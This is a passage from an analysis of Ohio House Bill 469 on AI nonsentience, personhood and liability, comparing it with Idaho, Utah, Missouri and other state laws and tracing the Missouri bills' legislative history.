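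TechNet has a stronger claim if it means negligence law, which can apply to careless developers whether or not software counts as a product. The Consumer Choice Center makes this broader argument, citing Ohio's consumer protection, negligence and data privacy laws. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that negligence law can push AI companies toward better testing and controls, much as it has in computer security. But an injured person has to prove carelessness, which is difficult while standards for safe AI are still developing.

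House Bill 469 would probably extend liability for defects to software, since its definition of AI includes software. But the bill does not amend section 2307.71, so a developer could argue that "principles of product liability" still require a tangible product. A court would have good reason to reject that argument, because it would leave section 1357.06(B) with little effect on most AI systems.

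Scott conceded that covering software would be a "significant burden" for any software company. He thought it could be prohibitive for open-source developers, who publish their code for others to use and modify, and he asked for an exemption. Existing law also protects many of these developers because it covers only products "intended for sale or lease". The bill's definition of "developer" has no such limit, so a volunteer who gave a program away could be liable for a defect in it. An exemption would fix this, but it should probably not protect a company that builds a paid service on open-source code.

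In response to developers' concerns, Claggett told Evans, "We're not gonna blame these companies" for misuse if their software is correct. Section 1357.06(B) largely has that effect. The definition of "owner" weakens this protection for companies that operate their own AI, and removing the word "creates" would fix only part of the problem. TechNet's phrase "existential risk" is hard to justify for a developer that sells a sound product and leaves its operation to others. It is more plausible for a small company that runs its own AI system, if section 1357.06(A) imposes strict liability.

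The Consumer Choice Center also worries that a small publisher could be responsible for a defamatory sentence written by a chatbot. A publisher can already be liable for defamation, but the US Constitution generally requires some degree of fault. A strict reading of the bill would conflict with that requirement. The group's other concern is that companies might collect more user data to prove they are supervising their AI. That is possible, because the bill does not specify what proof of oversight would be enough.

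### Reaching a parent company

Suppose the vendor is a wealthy company's subsidiary and has almost no money of its own. A judgment against the vendor would be worth little unless the client could pierce the corporate veil by persuading a court to hold the parent company liable for the subsidiary's debt.

Ohio courts rarely allow this. In a case known as *Belvedere*, the Ohio Supreme Court (1993) set a test with three requirements, all of which the plaintiff must prove:

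- The parent's control was so complete that the subsidiary had no separate mind, will or existence.
- The parent used that control to commit fraud or an illegal act against the plaintiff.
- The control and the wrongdoing caused the plaintiff's loss.

The Ohio Supreme Court's *Dombroski v. WellPoint, Inc.* (2008) expanded the second requirement to include "a similarly unlawful act". Kimberly Dombroski, who was deaf, sued her insurer's parent company after the insurer refused to cover a second cochlear implant. The court assumed that the parent completely controlled the insurer, but ruled against her because an insurer's bad faith was not an exceptional enough wrong. It warned that under a looser test "virtually every close corporation", meaning one with only a few shareholders, "could be pierced when sued".

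Section 1357.11 of House Bill 469 shields parent companies, controlling entities and "key stakeholders" from liability for violations of the bill unless the plaintiff proves at least one of three things. The first is that someone intentionally underfunded an AI-related subsidiary or shell company to avoid paying damages. The second is that someone used a corporate structure to "misrepresent, obscure, or deflect liability". The third is that a parent, controlling entity or key stakeholder directly controlled decisions about the AI while trying to use layers of companies to avoid liability.

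Although the section is worded as a protection, it would make piercing the corporate veil easier. None of its three conditions requires complete control of the subsidiary or proof of fraud. The client could reach the vendor's parent by showing that the parent had deliberately underfunded the vendor. The section's opening words closely match *Section 2307.98* of the Ohio Revised Code, the state's rule for asbestos claims, and may have come from it. But the asbestos rule requires a plaintiff to prove all three of its conditions, including actual fraud.

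The condition about deflecting liability is the most open to dispute. Companies often create subsidiaries to limit their liability. This is normally legal, and the bill does not specify when it becomes improper. "Key stakeholders" is also undefined and might include a major lender or customer.

The bill might even reach some sister companies, which have the same owners but do not own each other. In *Minno v. Pro-Fab, Inc.* (2009), the Ohio Supreme Court barred an injured ironworker from reaching the assets of his employer's sister company, although the employer had no general liability insurance. Under House Bill 469, however, a sister company that made the decisions about an AI system could arguably be a "controlling entity".

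### Safety duties and incident reports

Section 1357.09 requires developers, manufacturers and owners to "prioritize safety mechanisms". Regular evaluations or risk assessments "may be required", but the section doesn't specify by whom. Scott considered the duty too abstract and proposed that companies disclose how they modeled risk during development. His version would be easier to enforce, because a court can more easily check whether a company published a disclosure than whether it gave safety enough priority.

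Under section 1357.10, calling an AI system "aligned", "ethically trained" or "value locked" does not by itself reduce liability. "Aligned" usually means that a system pursues the goals people intend for it. The vendor in Toledo could not defend itself by citing the word in its brochure, but it could still present the tests behind the claim. The rule is sensible, though a court would be unlikely to accept a marketing label as proof of safety even without it.

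Section 1357.12 would also require owners or developers to promptly notify "the relevant authorities" of incidents involving death, significant bodily harm or major property damage, but it names no agency and sets no deadline. It is also unclear whether a report from the owner would excuse the developer. The $40,000 payment might not have to be reported, since lost money is not obviously property damage.

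The bill sets no penalty for failing to report or for breaking any of its other rules, and it creates no agency to enforce them, which helps explain why Meeker found no direct fiscal effect. Meeker also suggested that the bill might clarify liability "to some extent" and make cases easier for courts to decide. That seems right when a defendant blames the AI itself, but in a case like the Toledo firm's, a court would first have to decide whether the bill imposes strict liability.

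## How does the bill compare with the laws of Idaho, Utah and other states?

House Bill 469 would do much more than the laws of Idaho and Utah, which forbid granting legal personhood to AI but don't declare it nonsentient or assign liability for the harm it causes. Those laws also cover animals, rivers and other nonhuman things, and their sponsors mainly wanted to keep animals and nature from gaining legal rights. The Ohio bill most closely resembles a Missouri bill from February 2025, which has much of the same wording and never passed.

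### What the Idaho and Utah laws cover

Idaho's law, *Personhood Status* (2023) in the Idaho Code, has two sentences. The first bars personhood for "environmental elements", AI, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects, but does not specify whom the ban binds. The second preserves the status of municipalities, corporations and other entities that Idaho law recognized before 1 July 2022. A court would more likely apply that date to kinds of entity than to individual ones, because corporations had legal status long before then. A literal reading would leave out a company formed in 2023.

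Tammy Nichols, the Republican representative who sponsored the law, added the second sentence after the first draft turned out to be too broad. That draft denied personhood to "animals", which could have included human beings, and made no exception for companies. The replacement bill, House Bill 720, passed the House 50–17 and the Senate 30–5, according to the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill 720* (2022).

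Utah's House Bill 249 followed in 2024, passing the House 58–11 and the Senate 19–6. The Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) denies legal personhood to eleven categories, including AI, land, bodies of water, weather, plants and "an astronomical object". The ban applies to courts, the Legislature, local legislative bodies and agencies that make rules or decide cases.

Utah's law has no clause preserving the legal personhood of companies, but it defines legal personhood to include the rights of "a person other than an individual", which implies that nonhuman persons such as companies already exist. The text is less drastic than its sponsor, Republican representative Walt Brooks, suggested when he told a committee that it identified personhood "as a human being, and that's it".

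| | Ohio House Bill 469 (proposed) | Idaho (2022) | Utah (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers besides AI | Nothing | Environmental elements, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects | Ten other categories |
| Whom it binds | Courts and agencies, and the people and companies that make or use AI | Not specified | Courts, legislative bodies and some agencies |
| Existing companies | Keep their status | Keep their status | Not mentioned, but probably keep their status |
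| Declares AI nonsentient | Yes | No | No |
| Names marriage, company office and property | Yes | No | No |
| Assigns liability for harm | Yes | No | No |

### Three cases under the three texts

The Ohio bill and the Idaho and Utah laws would all require a court to refuse to recognize an AI system as a person so that it could hold a bank account. Legal scholar Lawrence Solum described a more modest possibility to NPR, in which the law makes AI systems "limited-purpose legal persons" that can sue, own shares and write checks (Kaste, 2026, *Several states considering ban on legal personhood for AI*). The Ohio bill clearly rules this out by banning "any form" of personhood, whereas the Idaho and Utah laws are less specific.

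The Ohio bill would also stop a judge from finding that the system was conscious, which the other two laws would not.

In a 2024 article quoted by Liebman, Linda Halsey argued that Idaho should repeal its ban on AI personhood because it "conflicts with corporate personhood in the context of autonomous corporations", which are companies that operate through AI. Idaho treats such a company as a person and the AI as a nonperson, even though the AI may make every decision to buy land or sign a contract for the company.

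A company has always been a separate legal person from whoever manages it, so a court can, without contradiction, recognize a company as a person but not the software that runs it. This leaves a loophole in both Idaho's and Utah's laws, because an AI system that controlled a company could use most of the powers those laws were meant to deny it.

The Ohio bill would void any appointment of an AI system as an officer, director or manager. A company that had made such an appointment would remain a legal person but would need humans in those posts, even if they only approved what the software recommended. The bill doesn't settle what happens to contracts the company signed while an AI system was its only manager.

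The third case is the bookkeeping agent that sends $40,000 to the wrong account. The Idaho and Utah laws would keep the client from suing the agent, but they have no rule about whom to sue instead, so the client would rely on ordinary negligence, contract and product liability law. Under the Ohio bill, the client would sue the firm that used the agent, although the bill leaves open whether a careful firm must pay.

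Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge, told Kaste that the law has "a hole" for AI agents that do something their users did not permit. She thinks courts may need to separate an agent's actions from its user's, as they do when an employee breaks company rules and commits a crime. The Ohio bill leaves little room for that approach because it would make the user responsible for "any direct or indirect harm".

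### Why Idaho and Utah passed their laws

Nichols told an Idaho Senate committee that the agriculture industry had brought the issue to her because it feared that personhood for farm animals would interfere with its business. She also thought that giving nonhumans rights equal to people's would devalue human rights. She conceded that nobody was seeking nonhuman personhood in Idaho and called her bill "proactive".

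Brooks got the idea from a constituent and at first thought it silly. He changed his mind after reading about environmentalists who used personhood "as a weapon", and he cited a river in Brazil and an elephant in a New York zoo. His colleague Norm Thurston argued that Utah had other ways to protect animals, and that treating them as persons would create new problems, such as deciding who would be their guardian. Opponents of the Utah bill wanted to keep personhood available as a way to get water to the shrinking Great Salt Lake, according to KSL's *Utah passes new bill to define personhood amid environmentalist pushback*.

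Liebman, who directs an animal law program at the University of San Francisco, reviewed the hearing recordings and concluded that the sponsors had created a "moral panic". Nichols' main AI example was a proposed robot brothel in Texas whose backers, she said, "were getting ready to give workers' rights to those robots". Liebman found no sign that anyone had proposed this, and Houston's city council banned the business. Nichols also said that an orangutan had brought its personhood from Argentina to Florida, but an Argentine appeals court had already vacated the ruling that made the animal a person.

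Liebman's sympathies are clear, but these corrections are specific and persuasive, and they show that the sponsors exaggerated the threat. They do not refute Thurston's argument, which would hold even if no court had ever called an animal a person.

Liebman also connects the laws to the belief that humans are made in the image of God, which Claggett gives as a reason for his own bill. The evidence for this in Utah is weak. Brooks once named the Bible as the book that best explains his political philosophy.

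### The lawsuit against Utah's law

The Nonhuman Rights Project, the group behind the elephant case, sued Utah in January 2025 with Joel Ban, a Salt Lake City lawyer. Its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* argued that the law violated the separation of powers in Utah's constitution. The group objected that the Legislature had dictated conclusions in advance to judges, who have long developed the common law by recognizing new rights. It also argued that the law was vague and put the personhood of companies in doubt.

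The State of Utah (2025) asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the plaintiffs lacked standing (a sufficient stake to sue) and that the dispute was a political question. According to Liebman, the trial court dismissed the complaint in May 2025 as nonjusticiable, or unsuitable for a court to decide, so the ruling did not settle whether the law is constitutional. Liebman's account ends there, but The Regulatory Review described the case as pending in June 2026, which would be right only if the plaintiffs had appealed or filed again.

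A similar challenge to the personhood sections of House Bill 469 might fail for the same reason. The liability sections would be easier to challenge, because a company that had to pay damages under them would have an obvious stake in the outcome.

### Where Ohio's wording came from

Representative Amato introduced Missouri's House Bill 1462, the "AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act", on 25 February 2025, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 1462* (2025). Claggett introduced Ohio's bill almost seven months later.

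Missouri's *House Bill No. 1462* contains nearly all of the Ohio bill's provisions, often in the same words. Both bills list the same three marketing labels, such as "value locked", that do not excuse liability. Ohio's drafters probably worked from the Missouri bill or from a model bill that both states used.

The Ohio bill defines "emergent properties" but never uses the term. Missouri's House Bill 1462 does the same, so the definition probably came from the Missouri bill.

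Missouri's bill would void any attempt "to shift blame solely onto an AI system", which is what worries Claggett. Ohio changed the text to void only attempts to hold an AI system liable, which leaves more room to blame the AI. Restoring Missouri's wording would serve Claggett's purpose better.

### How Missouri revised the text

House Bill 1462 stalled after its referral to committee in May 2025. Several Missouri legislators filed nearly the same text for 2026, including Representative Miller (*House Bill No. 1746*) and Senator Moon (*Senate Bill No. 859*). Senator Joe Nicola, a Republican, added similar language to a broader AI bill, Senate Bill 1012.

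Committees in both Missouri chambers then rewrote the text, and their versions address many of the complaints witnesses made about Ohio's bill. The table draws on the Missouri House of Representatives' *House Committee Substitute for House Bill Nos. 1746 & 1769* and the Missouri Senate's *Senate Committee Substitute for Senate Bill No. 1012*.

| Problem in the original text | House committee's version | Senate committee's version |
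|---|---|---|
| Broad definition of AI | Uses the definition in federal law | Adds that the system must act autonomously and materially influence real decisions |
| Overlapping roles | Replaces "owner" with "deployer" and drops "manufacturer" | Keeps both terms and adds "operator" |
| Burden on open-source developers | Exempts free programs with an approved license from the definition of "developer" | No exemption |
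| No standard for oversight | Accepts compliance with a federal risk framework | Requires documented oversight that meets industry standards |
| No agency named for incident reports | No change | Names the attorney general |
| Liability of parent companies | Drops the rule on piercing the corporate veil | Keeps the rule |

The federal definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people. Adopting it would give Ohio a term that other laws already use, but it might cover GPS navigation, which recommends a route. The Senate committee's extra condition would be more likely to exclude a spellchecker.

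The change from "owner" to "deployer" achieves less than it seems to, because the House committee gave "deployer" the old definition of "owner". That definition includes the word "creates", so a developer still counts as a deployer too. The committee also mistakenly wrote "nor shall wrongdoing by the developer impute liability to the developer", which would protect developers from liability for their own misconduct. The drafters presumably meant "deployer" in one of the two places.

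The House version's oversight standard is clearer than Ohio's. A company could show proper oversight by following the AI Risk Management Framework of the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. A company that did so would avoid punitive damages and criminal liability, even for gross negligence, but could still owe ordinary damages.

Under the Senate committee's version, nobody could avoid liability by blaming only the "autonomous or emergent behavior" of an AI system. It also barred AI from making final decisions on matters such as corporate governance and financial reporting. This would narrow the gap that Halsey identified, because a human manager would have to make those decisions rather than merely hold the title.

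### The White House call and the end of the Missouri bills

When Nicola brought Senate Bill 1012 up for debate, two fellow Republicans raised President Trump's executive order against state AI rules because they feared Missouri would lose federal money for rural broadband. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that Nicola then called Alex Meyer, the White House director of intergovernmental affairs, to defend the bill. Nicola said Meyer considered the bill too broad and too strict on developers, and thought some penalties were "a bit steep".

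Nicola disagreed but was willing to "soften it for the developers", and by April he was working on an eleventh version. He told Mitchell that a threat to withhold funds "makes me want to push back even harder". The Senate passed the bill on 6 May 2026. Six days later, the House Committee on Emerging Issues voted it down, as FastDemocracy's *SB 1012* records.

The vote was unanimous, according to the Columbia Missourian. The same committee had earlier approved its own version of the act 10–0, so the ban on AI personhood was probably not why Nicola's bill failed. His bill also regulated political advertisements and chatbots. A witness from Americans for Prosperity, a group that favors limited government, objected to its "wide range of unrelated mandates", and the Missouri Chamber of Commerce and Industry complained about drafting errors. NetChoice (2026), a technology trade group, told the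 committee that the bill's compliance standards were "impossible".

The House bills died when the legislature adjourned that month, according to Ungovr, a tracker of state laws. Ungovr attributes the failure of Missouri's broader AI bills partly to federal pressure. That pressure clearly delayed Nicola's bill and led him to revise it. The evidence that it decided the final vote is weaker, because the Senate had passed the bill after the call.

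### How many states have such a law?

Four states have passed laws on AI personhood, but only Idaho and Utah directly forbid granting it. North Dakota and Tennessee instead passed laws defining "person". No state has enacted the combination of nonsentience, personhood and liability rules that Missouri and Ohio considered.

North Dakota's 2023 law provides a general definition for interpreting the state's statutes, though The Regulatory Review counts it as a ban on AI personhood. The first version was a ban and would have denied personhood even to corporations, but legislators removed the prohibition before passing the bill, as Liebman notes.

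Tennessee's Senate Bill 837, which became law in April 2026, excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in the state's code. The House passed it 93–2 and the Senate 26–6, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849*. In the Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), the sponsors had cited robots appointed as chief executives. Their original bill also defined "life", but the Senate cut that part. Such a definition of "person" keeps AI from using rights that statutes give to a "person", but it does not expressly stop a judge from recognizing other rights under the common law.

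Oklahoma's House passed a ban on AI personhood 94–2 in March 2026. Its sponsor, Republican representative Cody Maynard, said that AI should have no more rights "than a hammer would", according to Oklahoma Voice's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*. LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026) dates the bill's last action to 21 April and shows no final passage.

In September 2026, Democratic representative Adrielle Camuel of Kentucky announced a proposal to confirm that AI is not a person, according to *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026). It would also keep people criminally responsible for crimes they commit using AI. Ohio's bill has a similar aim but relies on civil concepts such as negligence and product liability.

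Bills limited to AI seem to divide the parties less than bills that also cover animals and nature. Democrats cast 34 of the 39 votes against the broader Idaho and Utah laws, whereas the AI-only bills in Tennessee and Oklahoma each drew only two opposing votes in the House. Washington's pending bill is of the older, broader type. It copies Utah's eleven categories, and its sponsor introduced it after voters in Everett gave the Snohomish River legal rights.

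Claggett told Kaste in May 2026 that he hoped enough states would pass such bills to persuade Congress to ban AI personhood nationwide.
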